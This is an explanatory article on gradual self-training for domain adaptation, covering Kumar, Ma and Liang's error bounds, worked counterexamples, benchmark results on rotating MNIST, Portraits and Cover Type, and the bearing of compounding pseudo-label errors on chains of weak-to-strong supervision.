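# Gradual self-training across shifting data, and what it shows about chains of supervision

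## Adapting a classifier step by step without new labels

Gradual self-training is a method for keeping a classifier accurate as its data change, without new labels. A classifier is a program that learns from labelled examples to sort inputs, such as photographs, into classes. Once it is in use, its inputs often drift away from those examples. Sensors age, roads look different in the rain, and the neural signals that a brain-machine interface reads can change within a day. Labelling a large new set every time is impractical, but unlabelled data from each stage of the drift are often easy to collect. In gradual self-training, the classifier labels a batch that differs only slightly from its training data, and a new classifier learns from those labels. The process repeats on the next batch until it reaches data that the original classifier could not have handled.

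Nothing in this loop checks the labels. *Understanding Self-Training for Gradual Domain Adaptation* (Kumar, Ma and Liang, 2020) gave the method its first theory, starting from a tradeoff between the size and number of steps. A classifier handles a small shift better than a large one, but each step can reduce its accuracy, so taking more steps may reduce it further. Whether many small steps work better than one large step depends on how a mistake at one step affects the later ones.

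The same question matters to people who plan to supervise strong AI models with weaker ones. They hope for weak-to-strong generalization, in which a strong model outperforms the weaker model whose labels it learned from. If each model in a series trains a stronger successor and no human can check the later labels, the plan's success depends on whether early mistakes compound, add up, or fade along the series.

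### The terms

A domain is a probability distribution over inputs x and labels y, where y is either −1 or 1 in the two-class case. Domain 0, the source, is the only one with labelled examples. Domain T is the target, where the classifier must finally work. The intermediate domains, 1 to T − 1, lie between them in a known order. Domains 1 to T each supply n unlabelled examples.

A model M gives every input a score M(x), and the sign of the score is its prediction. A prediction that stands in for a true label during training is a pseudo-label:

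ŷ = sign(M(x))

This is a hard label, which gives one class and omits the model's confidence. A soft label includes the confidence as a probability, usually σ(M(x)) = 1/(1 + e^(−M(x))). A score of 0.4 gives the hard label 1, or the soft label "positive with probability 0.6".

The decision boundary is where the model's score M(x) is zero, and the margin of a correctly classified point is its distance from that boundary. For a linear model with weights w and offset c, the margin is y(w·x + c)/‖w‖. Kumar and colleagues consider only models whose score changes by at most R when the input moves by one unit. Any point with y·M(x) of 1 or more then lies at least 1/R from the boundary, so a small R guarantees these points a wide margin.

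Training also needs a penalty for each point. Writing m for y·M(x), the ramp loss is

r(m) = min(max(1 − m, 0), 1)

The ramp loss is zero for a point on the correct side of the boundary with a margin m of at least 1, rises to 1 as the point nears the boundary, and stays at 1 on the wrong side. The more common hinge loss, max(1 − m, 0), has no upper limit, so one badly misplaced point with m = −9 adds as much to the total loss as ten points on the boundary. The same point adds only 1 under the ramp loss, and this robustness is useful when some of the labels are wrong.

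Finally, the Wasserstein distance measures how far apart two domains are. Think of each distribution as a heap of sand, and of a pairing as a plan that assigns every grain of the first heap a place x′ in the second:

W_p(P, Q) = (smallest average of ‖x − x′‖^p over all pairings)^(1/p)

If we picture the data as sand, the Wasserstein distance for p = 1 is the average distance a grain travels under the plan that minimizes that average. For p = ∞, it is the longest distance any grain travels, under the plan that minimizes that maximum. If all the sand sits at one spot and 1 percent of it has to move 5 units away, the distance is 0.05 for p = 1 and 5 for p = ∞. Δ is the distance the data move per step, and Δ∞ is its order-infinity version. Kumar and colleagues use Δ∞, measured within each class, and assume that class proportions stay fixed. *Gradual Domain Adaptation* (He, Wang and colleagues,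 2023) allows any order p and averages the distance over the steps.

### Two intervals that move

In a one-dimensional example of gradual self-training, negatives are spread evenly from −2 to −1 and an equal number of positives from 1 to 2. Both groups move right by 0.5 per step for five steps. The source classifier has its threshold at 0 and labels everything to the right positive.

| Step | Negatives | Positives | Error with the threshold left at 0 | Threshold after retraining at each step | Error after retraining |
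|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2 to −1 | 1 to 2 | 0% | 0 | 0% |
| 1 | −1.5 to −0.5 | 1.5 to 2.5 | 0% | 0.5 | 0% |
| 2 | −1 to 0 | 2 to 3 | 0% | 1 | 0% |
| 3 | −0.5 to 0.5 | 2.5 to 3.5 | 25% | 1.5 | 0% |
| 4 | 0 to 1 | 3 to 4 | 50% | 2 | 0% |
| 5 | 0.5 to 1.5 | 3.5 to 4.5 | 50% | 2.5 | 0% |

Without adaptation, the source threshold works for two steps and then fails quickly, because the negatives move past it. Self-training directly on the target does not help. At step 5 every point lies to the right of 0, so every pseudo-label is positive, and a student trained on those labels predicts positive for everything. The error stays at 50 percent no matter how many rounds are run, because the labels include no negatives.

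At step 1, the negatives end at −0.5 and the positives begin at 1.5. The old threshold still separates them, so all the pseudo-labels are correct. The student is then trained on these labels. Its score has a slope of at most R = 1, so zero ramp loss requires every point to be at least one unit from the threshold. The gap is exactly two units wide, so the new threshold must be in the middle, at 0.5. Retraining thus moves the boundary along with the data and restores the margin of 1, which the shift had cut to 0.5 on the negative side. The next shift starts with the same margin, and the process repeats four more times.

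So the margin works as a buffer. The old classifier labels the new data correctly here because the shift, Δ∞ = 0.5, is smaller than the margin, 1/R = 1. Retraining matters just as much, because without it the shifts add up. Two steps of 0.5 would use up the whole buffer, and smaller steps would only take longer to do so.

In one dimension the failure is mild, because the stale threshold still classifies the positives correctly. Kumar and colleagues construct a worse case in two dimensions. The positive point starts at (1, 1) and the negative one at (−1, −1), and the source classifier uses only the second coordinate. Over two steps, the positive point's second coordinate moves from 1 to 1/3 to −1/3, with the signs reversed for the negative point. The classifier's accuracy falls from 100 percent to zero, so self-training on the target alone learns from labels that are all wrong. A classifier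 that used the first coordinate would have been right throughout, and gradual self-training with unlimited data keeps the error at zero in this case too.

### The algorithm, line by line

As Kumar and colleagues run it, the procedure is short:

1. Train a regularized model on the labelled source examples. (Regularization is any restraint on the model during training; the bound R is one.)
2. Take the n unlabelled examples of the next domain.
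3. Give each example the hard label that the current model predicts for it.
4. Discard the 10 percent of examples on which the model is least confident.
5. Train the model on the remaining examples as if the pseudo-labels were true, again with regularization.
6. Go back to line 2 with the new model. After the target domain, stop and keep the last model.

Line 4 is a practical addition that the theory leaves out. The rest fits into one formula, in which ℓ is the loss and the sum runs over the examples of domain t:

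Mₜ = the model M that minimizes (1/n) Σ ℓ(M(xᵢ), sign(Mₜ₋₁(xᵢ)))

The procedure uses true labels only in line 1. After that, each model learns only from the model immediately before it, and the source data are not used again. A mistake in the pseudo-labels at step 3 is therefore never checked against true labels. Only the shape of the data or the constraint on the student model could correct it.

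### Three fates for an error

A simple rule describes what can happen. Let e(t) be the error after step t:

e(t+1) = a·e(t) + b

The term b is fresh error, which each step would add even with a perfect teacher, for instance because n is finite or because the classes overlap. The factor a says what becomes of inherited error. Start with an error of 1 percent, let b be 1 percentage point, and change only a:

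| | Start | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Step 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a = 2 | 1% | 3% | 7% | 15% | 31% | 63% |
| a = 1 | 1% | 2% | 3% | 4% | 5% | 6% |
| a = 0.5 | 1% | 1.5% | 1.75% | 1.88% | 1.94% | 1.97% |

When a is above 1, the error grows exponentially, and a long chain fails unless it starts out almost perfect. When a equals 1, the error grows linearly. The chain corrects earlier errors only when a is below 1. The error then settles at b/(1 − a), here 2 percent, whatever its starting value. A chain that begins at 20 percent error, for example, is down to 2.6 percent after five steps.

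The two moving intervals start with no error and add none at any step, so their final error is zero for any value of a. The example therefore illustrates the mechanism well but is little help in judging its risks.

Researchers have proved results of all three kinds. Kumar and colleagues prove a general bound in which each step multiplies the error, and He and colleagues prove one in which each step only adds to it. For two well-separated Gaussian clouds, Kumar and colleagues also show that an idealized version of the chain recovers the best possible classifier from a slightly wrong start. The first two results are upper bounds, and a real chain can do much better than its bound, so experiments are needed to measure its actual error.

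### The test datasets

Nearly all of those experiments use the same few datasets.

**Rotating MNIST** uses MNIST, a collection of small images of handwritten digits. Kumar and colleagues rotate the source images by 0 to 5 degrees, gradually increase the angle to 60 degrees over 42,000 unlabelled images, and test at 55 to 60 degrees. Each image appears at only one angle, so the model cannot follow a single digit as it turns. The version by He and colleagues is easier, with a total rotation of 45 degrees and the same 50,000 images at both ends of the rotation. Accuracies from the two versions are not comparable.

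**Portraits** holds yearbook photographs of American high school seniors, and the task is to classify gender. The first 2,000 pictures (1905 to 1935) are the source, the next 14,000 (up to 1969) are the intermediate data, and the 2,000 after that (1969 to 1973) are the target. A classifier trained on the source is 98 percent accurate on pictures from the source years but only about 75 percent accurate on the target. The shift occurred naturally, and it violates one assumption of the theory because the proportion of women changes over the years.

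In the **Cover Type** dataset, the model must predict the kind of forest on a patch of land from 54 tabular features. Kumar and colleagues sort the patches by distance to water and use the nearest 50,000 as the source, the next 400,000 as intermediate data and the last 50,000 as the target.

**Colour-shift MNIST**, which He and colleagues use, adds a constant to every pixel. Pixel values lie between 0 and 1 in the source data and between 1 and 2 in the target data, with evenly spaced stages in between.

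On the three datasets that they tested, Kumar and colleagues compared gradual self-training with no adaptation, with repeated self-training on the target alone, and with repeated self-training on all the unlabelled data in one pool. Target accuracies in percent were:

| | Rotating MNIST | Cover Type | Portraits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source classifier, no adaptation | 31.9 | 62.8 | 75.3 |
| Self-training on the target only | 33.0 | 63.5 | 76.9 |
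| Self-training on the pooled data | 38.0 | 64.3 | 78.9 |
| Gradual self-training | 87.9 | 70.4 | 83.8 |

The pooled row shows how much the order of the data matters. It uses the same unlabelled images as the gradual row but not their order, and it scores 50 points lower on rotating MNIST. The gains on the two natural datasets are far smaller, and the one on Cover Type has a wide margin of error (7.6 points, plus or minus 3.7). Rotation is about as clean a gradual shift as anyone could design, so the MNIST result overstates how well the method works in general.

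Researchers still use these datasets as benchmarks. In *Learning Domain Trajectories with Flow Matching for Gradual Domain Adaptation*, Huang, Cao and colleagues (2026) replace the pseudo-label loop with a learned flow that carries the data's internal representations from one domain to the next. They report 97.0 percent on rotating MNIST (against 83.8 for plain gradual self-training), 99.2 on colour-shift MNIST (74.0), 87.6 on Portraits (82.6) and 76.1 on Cover Type (73.5). All the self-training figures except the colour-shift one match those Kumar and colleagues published in 2020, so Huang and colleagues probably copied them rather than rerunning the method, and part of the gap may come from differences in set-up.

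### From a traffic camera to a theory

Before gradual self-training was introduced, Hoffman, Darrell and Saenko (2014) studied how to classify test images that keep changing and do not fall into separate domains, in *Continuous Manifold Based Adaptation for Evolving Visual Domains*. One test used a fixed traffic camera that took a picture every three minutes through day, night, fog and snow. The classifier had 50 labelled pictures, covering two and a half hours, and had to detect whether there were cars at the intersection over the next five days. The other test was to tell sedans from trucks in models built up to 2000, with labels only for those from 1950 to 1954.

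The method summarizes the current images by a low-dimensional subspace, updates that subspace slightly with each new image, and keeps it aligned with the subspace of the source images so that the original classifier still applies. On the five days of traffic images, this raised the best classifier's average precision from 80.4 to 84.3 percent. Unlike in self-training, the classifier never learns from its own output, so its mistakes do not feed back into training and the recursion above does not apply.

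Few others took up the problem at first. *Incremental Adversarial Domain Adaptation for Continually Changing Environments* (2017), which adapts a robot's vision to a changing scene, still cites Hoffman and colleagues as a notable exception. In *Continuous Domain Adaptation*, Bobu, Tzeng and colleagues (2018) describe a self-driving car that learned in sunshine and then encounters rain. They adapt the model to the most similar conditions first and then to less similar ones, keeping earlier examples so that one model works in all weather.

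Kumar, Ma and Liang applied self-training, by then a standard way to use unlabelled data, once per domain. They proved an upper bound on the final error in a setting where a classifier adapted directly to the target can get every example wrong.

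## Which shifts are gradual enough

Kumar and colleagues call a shift gradual if no point can cross the classifier's margin in a single step. They find the longest move in each class separately and take the larger of the two:

Δ∞ = max(W∞ for the positives, W∞ for the negatives)

The shift at each step must stay below 1/R, so whether it is gradual enough depends on the model as well as the data. A shift of 0.8 per step is gradual enough for a model with R = 1, whose margin is one unit wide, but not for a model with R = 2, whose margin is half as wide. The total distance from source to target has no limit.

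The two-step counterexample from the previous section meets this condition. In that example, R is 1, and each point moves by 2/3 per step but by 4/3 in total. The source classifier labels every intermediate point correctly but gets every target point wrong.

Self-training succeeds with the intermediate domain because a student trained there cannot keep the old boundary. For zero ramp loss on the points (1, 1/3) and (−1, −1/3), its weights must satisfy w₁ + w₂/3 ≥ 1 and have length at most 1. The source weights (0, 1) give only 1/3. The weights of length 1 that qualify lie between (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6), and all of them classify the target correctly. A student trained directly on the target can also reach zero loss, for instance with weights (−1, 0), but the labels it fits are all wrong, so low training loss does not show that self-training succeeded.

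### Ruling out other explanations

Gradual self-training beat the other methods by about 50 points on rotating MNIST. More data or more training could explain that gap, so Kumar and colleagues controlled for both. They gave the target-only method as many unlabelled target images as the gradual method saw along its whole path, and ran the same number of self-training rounds for each method. All the methods started from the same kind of small convolutional network, which was 97 to 98 percent accurate on held-out source images.

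Kumar and colleagues could not produce extra target photographs for Portraits, so the fairer comparison is with the pooled method, which uses the same pictures as the gradual one and was 5 points less accurate. Self-training on the target was 7 points less accurate than the gradual method, but when they trained every method for 50 percent more epochs (passes through the data), target self-training rose from 76.9 to 80.7 percent, while the gradual method stayed at about 84. More than half of the original 7-point gap therefore came from too little training.

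The published version of Kumar and colleagues' paper adds an "oracle" classifier as a ceiling for each dataset. It reports that gradual self-training closed 94 percent of the gap between the source classifier and the oracle on rotating MNIST, 50 percent on Portraits and 45 percent on Cover Type.

Sometimes, though, self-training works well even without the order of the data. In a synthetic test with two Gaussian clouds in 100 dimensions, whose centres and shapes change steadily, the source classifier scored 47.7 percent on the target, no better than guessing. Self-training on the target scored 49.6, but the pooled method reached 92.5 and the gradual one 98.8. Repeated rounds on the pool presumably spread correct labels outward from the data nearest the source, even though the model had no information about which data those were.

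### Moving every point or replacing a few

A source can also turn into a target when a few target points replace a few source points at each step. This looks gradual by another common measure, total variation distance. *On Choosing and Bounding Probability Metrics* (Gibbs and Su, 2002) defines it as the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. Equivalently, it is the smallest share of points that must change to turn one distribution into the other, regardless of how far those points move.

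Suppose that all the points of a class sit at one spot and must reach another spot 10 units away in 20 steps. One route moves every point by 0.5 per step. The other sends 5 percent of the points the whole way at each step. A single step then measures as follows:

| | Every point moves 0.5 | 5 percent of points move 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Total variation | 1 | 0.05 |
| Wasserstein, order 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
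| Wasserstein, order 2 | 0.5 | 2.24 |
| Wasserstein, order infinity | 0.5 | 10 |

The replacement step is 20 times smaller than the other step in total variation, but the two are equal in order-1 Wasserstein distance, which averages over all points. Gibbs and Su show that the order-1 distance is never larger than the total variation multiplied by the diameter of the space. Replacing few enough points therefore always makes it small, and only higher-order Wasserstein distances reveal the long jumps.

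The choice of order therefore matters when someone applies a bound. He and colleagues proved a bound that holds for any order p and grows with the path length, TΔ. At order 1, both routes in the table have length 10, so the bound is the same for both. It is still a valid upper limit, but it gives no warning about replacement.

Kumar and colleagues tested replacement by keeping the source and target of rotating MNIST but changing the 20 domains between them. In domain i, a share i/20 of the images had the target's rotation of 55 to 60 degrees, and the rest had the source's 0 to 5 degrees, so each step was small in total variation. Gradual self-training scored 33.5 percent (plus or minus 1.5), about the same as the 33.0 percent (plus or minus 2.2) for direct adaptation.

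The reason is that, at every step, each new image is about 55 degrees from anything the classifier has learned. The source classifier labels only about a third of these images correctly, and its students learn from those labels. This result comes from one dataset and one replacement schedule, but the 54-point difference from the rotating version is far larger than the variation between runs.

The order-infinity distance is too strict if taken literally. A single image that jumps across the space makes Δ∞ huge, although it can cause at most one wrong pseudo-label. If a share q of the points jumps while the rest move less than 1/R, the jumps add at most q to the share of wrong pseudo-labels at that step. Kumar and colleagues similarly say, informally, that the method helps when most of the distribution shifts by a small amount. A q of 0.1 percent does little damage in a short chain. In the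 replacement experiment, q was about 5 percent at each of 20 steps, so the whole dataset had jumped by the end.

Research on data streams usually uses "gradual" drift to mean replacement, and calls smooth change "incremental". *Learning under Concept Drift* (2010) draws this distinction, and *Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective* (Barboza, Barddal and colleagues, 2026) still uses it. If an ageing sensor's readings all creep upward, the drift is incremental. *Characterizing Concept Drift* (2015) gives an example of gradual drift in which engineers replace a sensor, and readings from the new device become more common until only they remain. A stream described as drifting "gradually" may therefore have the kind of shift on which gradual self-training failed.

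Even these labels are unreliable. The same work's example of incremental drift is card fraud that changes as customers receive chip cards, but this looks much like replacement happening one customer at a time.

### Fixed proportions and separate classes

Kumar and colleagues measure Δ∞ within each class, so it is unaffected by changes in how common each class is. Suppose a classifier is wrong on 10 percent of positives and on no negatives. If positives grow from 10 to 90 percent of the data, its error rises from 1 to 9 percent, even though the distribution within each class is the same. This is why the theory needs fixed class proportions. The method still gained 8.5 points on Portraits, where class proportions change, so a moderate change need not make it fail.

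The theory also assumes that the classes stay separate. In every domain, some model with slope at most R must have a low ramp loss, which means that it classifies most points correctly with a margin of about 1/R. The model can differ between domains, so the same input may change its label. In the example of the two moving intervals, an input of 1.2 is positive in the source and negative in the target. Other methods rule out such changes. For example, *SWAT* (2025), which combines gradual adaptation with adversarial training, assumes that labels keep the same meaning across domains.

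If labels can change, two classes can trade places. For example, two clusters, one for each class, might start at opposite points of a circle with radius 1 and rotate around its centre by 30 degrees per step. Each point then moves 0.52 units per step, which is within the limit for R = 1. After six steps the clusters have swapped, so the unlabelled target data are identical to the unlabelled source data, but every label is reversed. The source classifier gets every example wrong with full confidence, and self-training directly on the target reinforces its mistakes. Gradual self-training gets every example right, because each student rotates its boundary by 30 degrees along with the data. Turning handwritten sixes and nines upside down produces nearly the same swap.

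Only the intermediate domains contain information about the swap. If the only intermediate domain were at 90 degrees, both clusters would lie exactly on the source classifier's boundary, and no amount of unlabelled data could determine which cluster was positive. *Gradual Domain Adaptation via Normalizing Flows* (2022) makes the general point that gradual self-training is unsuitable when adjacent domains are far apart, as they tend to be when few intermediate domains are available.

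Small steps do not help if the classes meet. Suppose the positives move along a line from 1 to −1 while the negatives move from −1 to 1, and both clusters reach 0 at the same moment. Afterwards there is again one cluster on each side, and the unlabelled data look the same whether the clusters passed through each other or turned back. Kumar and colleagues exclude this case in their Gaussian setting by requiring each class centre to stay at least a distance B from the midpoint between the classes and to move by at most B/4 per step. The two centres are therefore always at least eight times as far apart as the longest permitted step.

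### Checking gradualness without labels

Research papers usually assume that shifts are gradual. In October 2026, Huang and colleagues still followed what they call the standard assumption that the domains lie in order along a gradual path. Someone with real data has to use unlabelled batches to judge whether this is true, and these can sometimes refute the assumption but can never confirm it.

Unlabeled data can show that a step was not gradual, provided the class proportions are fixed. If we can match the old points of each class to new ones without moving any of them further than Δ∞, the same matching works for the whole batch, so the distance between the two batches is at most Δ∞. We can estimate this distance without labels, and if it is 1/R or more, the step was not gradual. An estimate of order 1 or 2 is enough, because, as *Statistical Aspects of Wasserstein Distances* (2018) notes,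 the distance never shrinks as the order rises. But a small distance doesn't prove that the step was gradual, since the classes may have swapped places.

Even the refutation is hard to do reliably in practice, because two batches of digits at the same angle contain different digits, which can be far apart pixel by pixel, and one odd image can determine the order-infinity distance. A sensible precaution is to compare the distance between successive batches with the distance between two random halves of a single batch. R is also hard to determine for a neural network. Replacement is easier to recognize, because every input in the middle of the sequence resembles inputs at one end or the other. Rotating MNIST is not a case of replacement, since digits rotated by 30 degrees resemble neither the source nor the target.

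Better statistics cannot turn these checks into a proof. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (2022) proves that, for an arbitrary classifier, labelled source data and unlabelled target data determine the target accuracy only if an assumption about the shift uniquely fixes the target labelling. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) explains that more unlabelled inputs give a more precise estimate of the input distribution but do not show which of the compatible labellings is correct. Assuming that the shift is gradual can select one labelling, as it does for the clusters on the circle, but the same unlabelled data cannot then also confirm that assumption.

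Automatic drift monitors also miss drift that changes the labelling but not the inputs. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) tested a set of monitors on simulated drift of this kind, and every metric changed by exactly zero in every time window and in both application areas. Monitors can also raise needless alarms. *On the Reliable Detection of Concept Drift from Streaming Unlabeled Data* (2017) criticizes existing label-free methods for reacting to any change in the inputs, whether or not it affects classification, and proposes including the classifier in the test.

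The classifier's confidence is useful evidence but can mislead. In the two-step counterexample, the source classifier's scores have magnitude 1 in the source and 1/3 in both later domains. The drop correctly indicates that the data have shifted. But the classifier is equally confident in the intermediate domain, where it labels every example correctly, and in the target, where it labels every example incorrectly.

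A few true labels are far more informative. On the circle, one labelled target example would identify both clusters. In a less tidy problem, 100 randomly chosen target examples with true labels are enough to measure accuracy to within about 10 percentage points, which would distinguish the rotating chain's 88 percent accuracy from the replacement chain's 34 percent.

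## When each step multiplies the error

Without true labels, only a proof can give any assurance about the final classifier. Kumar and colleagues prove a limit on how much the ramp loss can grow in a single step, then apply it T times. The ramp loss is never smaller than the error, because every misclassified point has a loss of 1. The guarantee is weak because it allows the loss to at least double at each step. But it cannot be improved much without further assumptions, because some chains do get exponentially worse under the same conditions.

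### The one-step bound

Write Lₜ(M) for the average ramp loss of model M on domain t, measured against the true labels. The bound compares the teacher Mₜ on domain t with its student Mₜ₊₁ on domain t + 1, under these conditions:

- Every model in the family has a slope of at most R. Kumar and colleagues first proved the theorem for linear models, and the published version covers any model with this property.
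- The shift is gradual, with Δ∞ below 1/R, and the class proportions stay the same.
- In each domain, some model in the family has a ramp loss of at most α*.
- The family is not too flexible. Its Rademacher complexity, which measures how well its models can match purely random labels on n points, is at most B/√n.

The student must also be the exact minimizer of the ramp loss on n fresh examples with hard labels. The proof needs the hard labels, the cap on the loss and the limit on the slope. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of examples,

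Lₜ₊₁(Mₜ₊₁) ≤ β·Lₜ(Mₜ) + α* + s

where β = 2/(1 − RΔ∞) and s = (4B + √(2 ln(2/δ)))/√n

The student's loss can therefore be as high as β times its teacher's loss plus two other terms. The first, α*, is the loss that even the best model for the new domain would have. The second, s, is a sampling term that shrinks as n grows but is still large at ordinary sample sizes. With 2,000 examples and δ = 0.05, it is at least 6 percentage points even if B is zero.

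### Where the factor comes from

The proof first limits the number of wrong pseudo-labels. When a point moves by at most Δ∞, its score changes by at most RΔ∞. The teacher can therefore mislabel a point in the new domain only if y·Mₜ(x) was already RΔ∞ or less in the old one. Each of these vulnerable points had a ramp loss of at least 1 − RΔ∞ before it moved. There cannot be many of them if the teacher's average loss was small, so the share v of wrong pseudo-labels satisfies

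v ≤ Lₜ(Mₜ)/(1 − RΔ∞)

If RΔ∞ = 0.5 and the teacher's loss was 1 percent, at most 2 percent of the pseudo-labels are wrong. This limit can be reached. Suppose 98 percent of the points had zero loss and the other 2 percent had a score of exactly 0.5 on the correct side, which makes the average loss 1 percent. If those 2 percent all move straight towards the boundary by the full distance, the teacher's score no longer separates any of them from the other class. (The appendix to the paper states this lemma with a 2 in place of the 1 in the numerator. Its own proof gives 1, which is also what the theorem needs.)

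The next part of the proof bounds the student's loss when some of its labels are wrong. The best model for the new domain, M*, has a loss of α* on the true labels. Replacing the true labels with the pseudo-labels changes only a share v of them, and no point's loss can change by more than 1, so the loss of M* rises to at most α* + v. The student minimizes the loss on the pseudo-labels, so it does at least as well on them as M*, apart from the sampling term s. Switching back to the true labels can add another v to the student's loss, bringing it to at most α* + 2v + s. In the example, 2 percent of wrong labels can leave the student with a loss of 4 percent, four times its teacher's.

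The wrong labels can raise the loss this much only if the student fits all of them and also loses an equal amount on points whose labels were right. Kumar and colleagues show that this can nearly happen, even without any shift. In their example, all the negatives are at −10 and most of the positives are at 10. A further 1 percent of the data are positives at 0, and 0.9 percent are positives at 1. The teacher's threshold is at 0.01, so it mislabels only the group at 0, and its loss is about 1 percent. A student with a slope of at most 1 can fully fit opposite labels only if the points are at least two units apart, and the groups at 0 and 1 are only one unit apart. The student gets the lowest training loss by fitting the larger group, at 0, and not the smaller one, at 1. Its threshold therefore moves to 1 or beyond, both groups incur the full loss on their true labels, and the total rises to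 1.9 percent.

### Chaining the steps

Applying the bound repeatedly gives the error recursion with a = β and b = α* + s, except that e(t) is now the ramp loss. The chain has T chances to draw an unlucky sample, so Kumar and colleagues allow each step a failure probability of δ/T, which replaces ln(2/δ) with ln(2T/δ) in s. If the source classifier's loss is α₀, the loss on the target is at most

β^T·α₀ + (α* + s)(1 + β + … + β^(T−1))

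They assume that α* is no larger than α₀ and round this up to a simpler expression:

L_T(M_T) ≤ β^(T+1)·(α₀ + s)

The table uses the sharper version, with α* = 0 and unlimited data, so the only loss is the source classifier's initial loss.

| RΔ∞ | β | Last step at which the bound is below 100%, from a 1% start | Starting loss that guarantees 10% after ten steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 6 | 1 in 10,000 |
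| 0.1 | 2.2 | 5 | 1 in 29,000 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 3 | 1 in 10 million |
| 0.9 | 20 | 1 | 1 in 100 trillion |

At RΔ∞ = 0.5, a loss of 1 percent can grow to 4 percent, then 16, then 64 in three steps, after which the bound is uninformative. Smaller steps help only up to a point, because the multiplier β is always at least 2, however little the data shift.

The bound is still useful when α₀, α* and s are all zero, because it is then zero for any number of steps and any β. So when the classes are separable and the unlabelled data unlimited, a chain that starts with zero loss keeps it. The two moving intervals are an example, and so is the two-step counterexample, in which β is 6. Starting with zero loss is a stricter condition than starting with zero error, though, because zero ramp loss also requires the full margin.

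With finite data, s is no longer zero, and the chain multiplies it too. Suppose RΔ∞ = 0.5, B = 1, δ = 0.05 and the chain starts with zero loss. Guaranteeing a loss of at most 10 percent after five steps then requires s to be below 0.03 percentage points, which takes about 600 million unlabelled examples per step. Each extra step in the chain multiplies that number by roughly 16. The two intervals would need far less data in practice, so this is a limit of the proof more than of the method.

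### A chain whose error keeps doubling

Kumar and colleagues show that the exponential growth can actually occur, so the upper bound isn't just the result of a loose proof. They construct a chain in which the loss after 2k steps is at least 2^k·α₀/2, until it reaches 50 percent. This happens even though the student has unlimited data and a single classifier is perfect on all the domains.

The construction as printed has a flaw. It leaves the mislabelled positives just across the boundary, at −0.1, where the first student would get a lower loss on the pseudo-labels (α₀ instead of 1.15α₀) by moving its threshold far to the left. That student would classify everything correctly, which would eliminate the error at the first step. The example works if the mislabelled points drift on to −1.

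In the repaired chain, R = 1 and half of the data are negatives, which stay at −10 throughout. Nearly all the positives are at 1, but a group of positives making up 1 percent of the data is at −1. The source classifier's threshold is at 0, so it mislabels only this group. A threshold at −5 would classify all the data correctly, both at the source and later.

Every two steps, a batch of positives crosses the threshold. It moves from 1 to 0.5, then to −0.1. In the third step it joins the mislabelled group at −1, while the next batch moves from 1 to 0.5. No point moves more than 0.9 in a step, so the shift is gradual. The table shows each batch's share of all the data.

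| Step | Batch that has just crossed | Total error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | | 1% |
| 2 | 0.5% | 1.5% |
| 4 | 1% | 2.5% |
| 6 | 2% | 4.5% |
| 8 | 4% | 8.5% |
| 10 | 8% | 16.5% |
| 12 | 16% | 32.5% |
| 14 | 17.5% | 50% |

The threshold stays at 0 throughout, so self-training does no better here than leaving the source classifier alone. When a batch stops at 0.5, it lies inside the margin, and moving the threshold to the left would reduce its loss. But the same move would increase the loss on the group at −1, whose pseudo-labels are negative, so the threshold moves only if the batch is larger than this mislabelled group. Once a smaller batch has crossed the threshold, it joins the mislabelled group, and a later batch would then have to be about twice as large to move the threshold.

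The initial 1 percent of errors leads to new ones by holding the boundary in place. Without those errors, the first student would move its threshold to the left and classify the batch correctly. More data would not help, because the student already has the exact distribution of the inputs but no sign that the labels at −1 are wrong.

Kumar and colleagues call their analysis tight because of this example, but the example matches their upper bound only in that both grow exponentially. The error in the example doubles about every two steps, which is a factor of about 1.4 per step, while the upper bound for moves of 0.9 allows a factor of 20 per step. They conclude that a slower-growing bound would need either stronger assumptions about the data or a different algorithm, and they think a different algorithm is unlikely to be enough.

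### Without a shift, the growth is linear

Even if the data do not shift, β is still 2, so the theorem allows the loss to double in every round. Kumar and colleagues prove that if all the domains are identical and the unlabelled data unlimited, the loss after T rounds is at most (T + 1)α₀. An initial loss of 1 percent can therefore grow to at most 11 percent after ten rounds, whereas repeated doubling would take it past 100 percent by the seventh.

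The proof keeps track of a second quantity, the unlabelled loss:

U(M) = average of r(|M(x)|)

This is the loss M would have if all its predictions were correct. It is large when much of the data lies close to the boundary, and it never exceeds the true loss, because |M(x)| is at least as large as y·M(x).

Self-training cannot increase U. The teacher's loss on its own pseudo-labels is exactly U(teacher). The student minimizes the loss on those labels, so its loss on them is at most U(teacher). Its own unlabelled loss, U(student), is no higher than its loss on those labels, so it is also at most U(teacher). If U starts at or below α₀, it stays at or below α₀.

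It remains to show that one round adds no more than U(teacher) to the true loss. Consider a single point. If its pseudo-label is right, the student's true loss on it equals its loss on the pseudo-label. If the pseudo-label is wrong, the teacher's loss on that point was already 1, and the student's cannot be higher. Averaging over all points gives

L(student) ≤ L(teacher) + U(teacher)

Each round thus adds at most α₀, and T rounds add at most T·α₀.

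After a shift, this last inequality still holds within the new domain, but U no longer has to stay small. In the doubling chain, every second shift brings a larger batch of points up to the boundary, and U rises each time. Exponential growth in the error therefore needs ever larger numbers of points from outside. Retraining repeatedly on the same points can do harm, but only at a steady rate.

U is also practical because anyone can compute it without labels. Its average over a new batch limits how much damage the retraining itself can do in that step, but not the damage from the shift. A high value means only that damage is possible. In the two-step counterexample, U is 2/3 even at the first step, which is harmless.

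### Why real chains do so much better

On rotating MNIST, Kumar and colleagues split the 42,000 intermediate images into batches of 2,000, giving 21 rounds. Even with β at its minimum of 2, the bound multiplies the starting loss by 2²², or about 4 million. In the experiment, the error rose from between 2 and 3 percent on source images to 12 percent on the target, an average factor of about 1.08 per round. The comparison is rough because the theorem concerns ramp loss with two classes, while the experiment measured errors on ten digits. Discarding the least confident examples helped keep the error down, but without that step the target error was still only about 20 percent, an average factor of 1.1 per round.

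Doubling the number of rounds to 42, by using batches of 1,000, is an even clearer test. At β = 2, this makes the bound 2 million times larger. But measured accuracy went from 87.9 to 90.4 percent on rotating MNIST, a difference within the margin of error, and was 83.8 percent on Portraits with either batch size. *Understanding Gradual Domain Adaptation* (Wang, Li and Zhao, 2022) calls the exponential bound pessimistic because it implies that every additional domain increases the error, while in practice a fairly large number of them helps.

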